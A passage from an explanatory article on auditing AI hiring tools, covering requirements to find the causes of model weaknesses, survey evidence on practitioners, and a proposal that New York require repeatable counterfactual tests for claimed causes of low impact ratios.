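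One requirement is that auditors investigate whether a weakness comes from something like a shortcut or an unstable feature, "rather than reporting only the performance loss". They must support any cause they name with tests. Another requirement is that they explain the model's behaviour where this helps answer the audit's question, without treating the explanations as proof of the true cause, because explanations can be unstable or misleading. DeGrave's team met both requirements when they used saliency maps to decide which parts of an X-ray to edit. For failures that involve several parts of a system, the researchers recommend reproducing the failure and checking whether the evidence fits the proposed cause.

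Researchers have written more about explanations than about finding what went wrong. Owotogbe and colleagues cite 33 of their 74 studies in support of explainability and seven in support of identifying the source of a failure.

In the survey, 81% of all ratings expressed agreement, so the ideas appeal to practitioners, but most respondents had little experience of such audits. Forty per cent had assessed robustness for less than a year, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The researchers have not tried the requirements in a real audit, so nobody knows how often an auditor who follows them would find the right cause, or what it would cost.

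### Whether the law should require causes

An employer with a ratio of 0.60 can't repair its tool without knowing what lowers the scores. If the law requires only the ratio, the easiest response is to improve the ratio, for example by switching to pooled data, and the tool may go on rejecting the same people. A required investigation of the cause would make it harder to improve the ratio without repairing the tool.

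A company required to name a cause can easily comply by telling a plausible story. Dark skin was a plausible explanation for false matches in face recognition, but direct tests found no clear effect. A regulator can recalculate an impact ratio from a published table in a minute, but would need specialists to judge a vendor's account of a neural network's internals, and two specialists might disagree. Human recruiters would do no better at explaining their decisions. One commenter on New York's rule argued that no company could explain why it had rejected a particular CV, because a recruiter decides in about ten seconds and records no reason.

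A law could avoid much of this problem by accepting a claimed cause only if it comes with a test that another auditor can repeat. If a vendor claims that the word "women's" lowers women's scores, the auditor can delete the word from every résumé and run the tool again with the same threshold. If women's selection rate rises from 30% to 45% while men's stays at 50%, the ratio of women's rate to men's rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the word accounts for most of the gap. If women's rate rises only to 31%, the vendor has to look for another cause. The test requires only black-box access, much less than some researchers want for audits of language models.

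These tests can miss causes that nobody thinks to vary, and they cost more than a table of ratios. It would make sense to require them only when an employer's data show a low ratio and a second sample of applicants confirms it. Employers who find no cause should be allowed to say so, since penalizing them would encourage them to invent one.

New York would first have to improve the reporting of rates. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep all the audits in one public place. Without something like that register, the city can't order anyone to investigate a low ratio that the employer never published.
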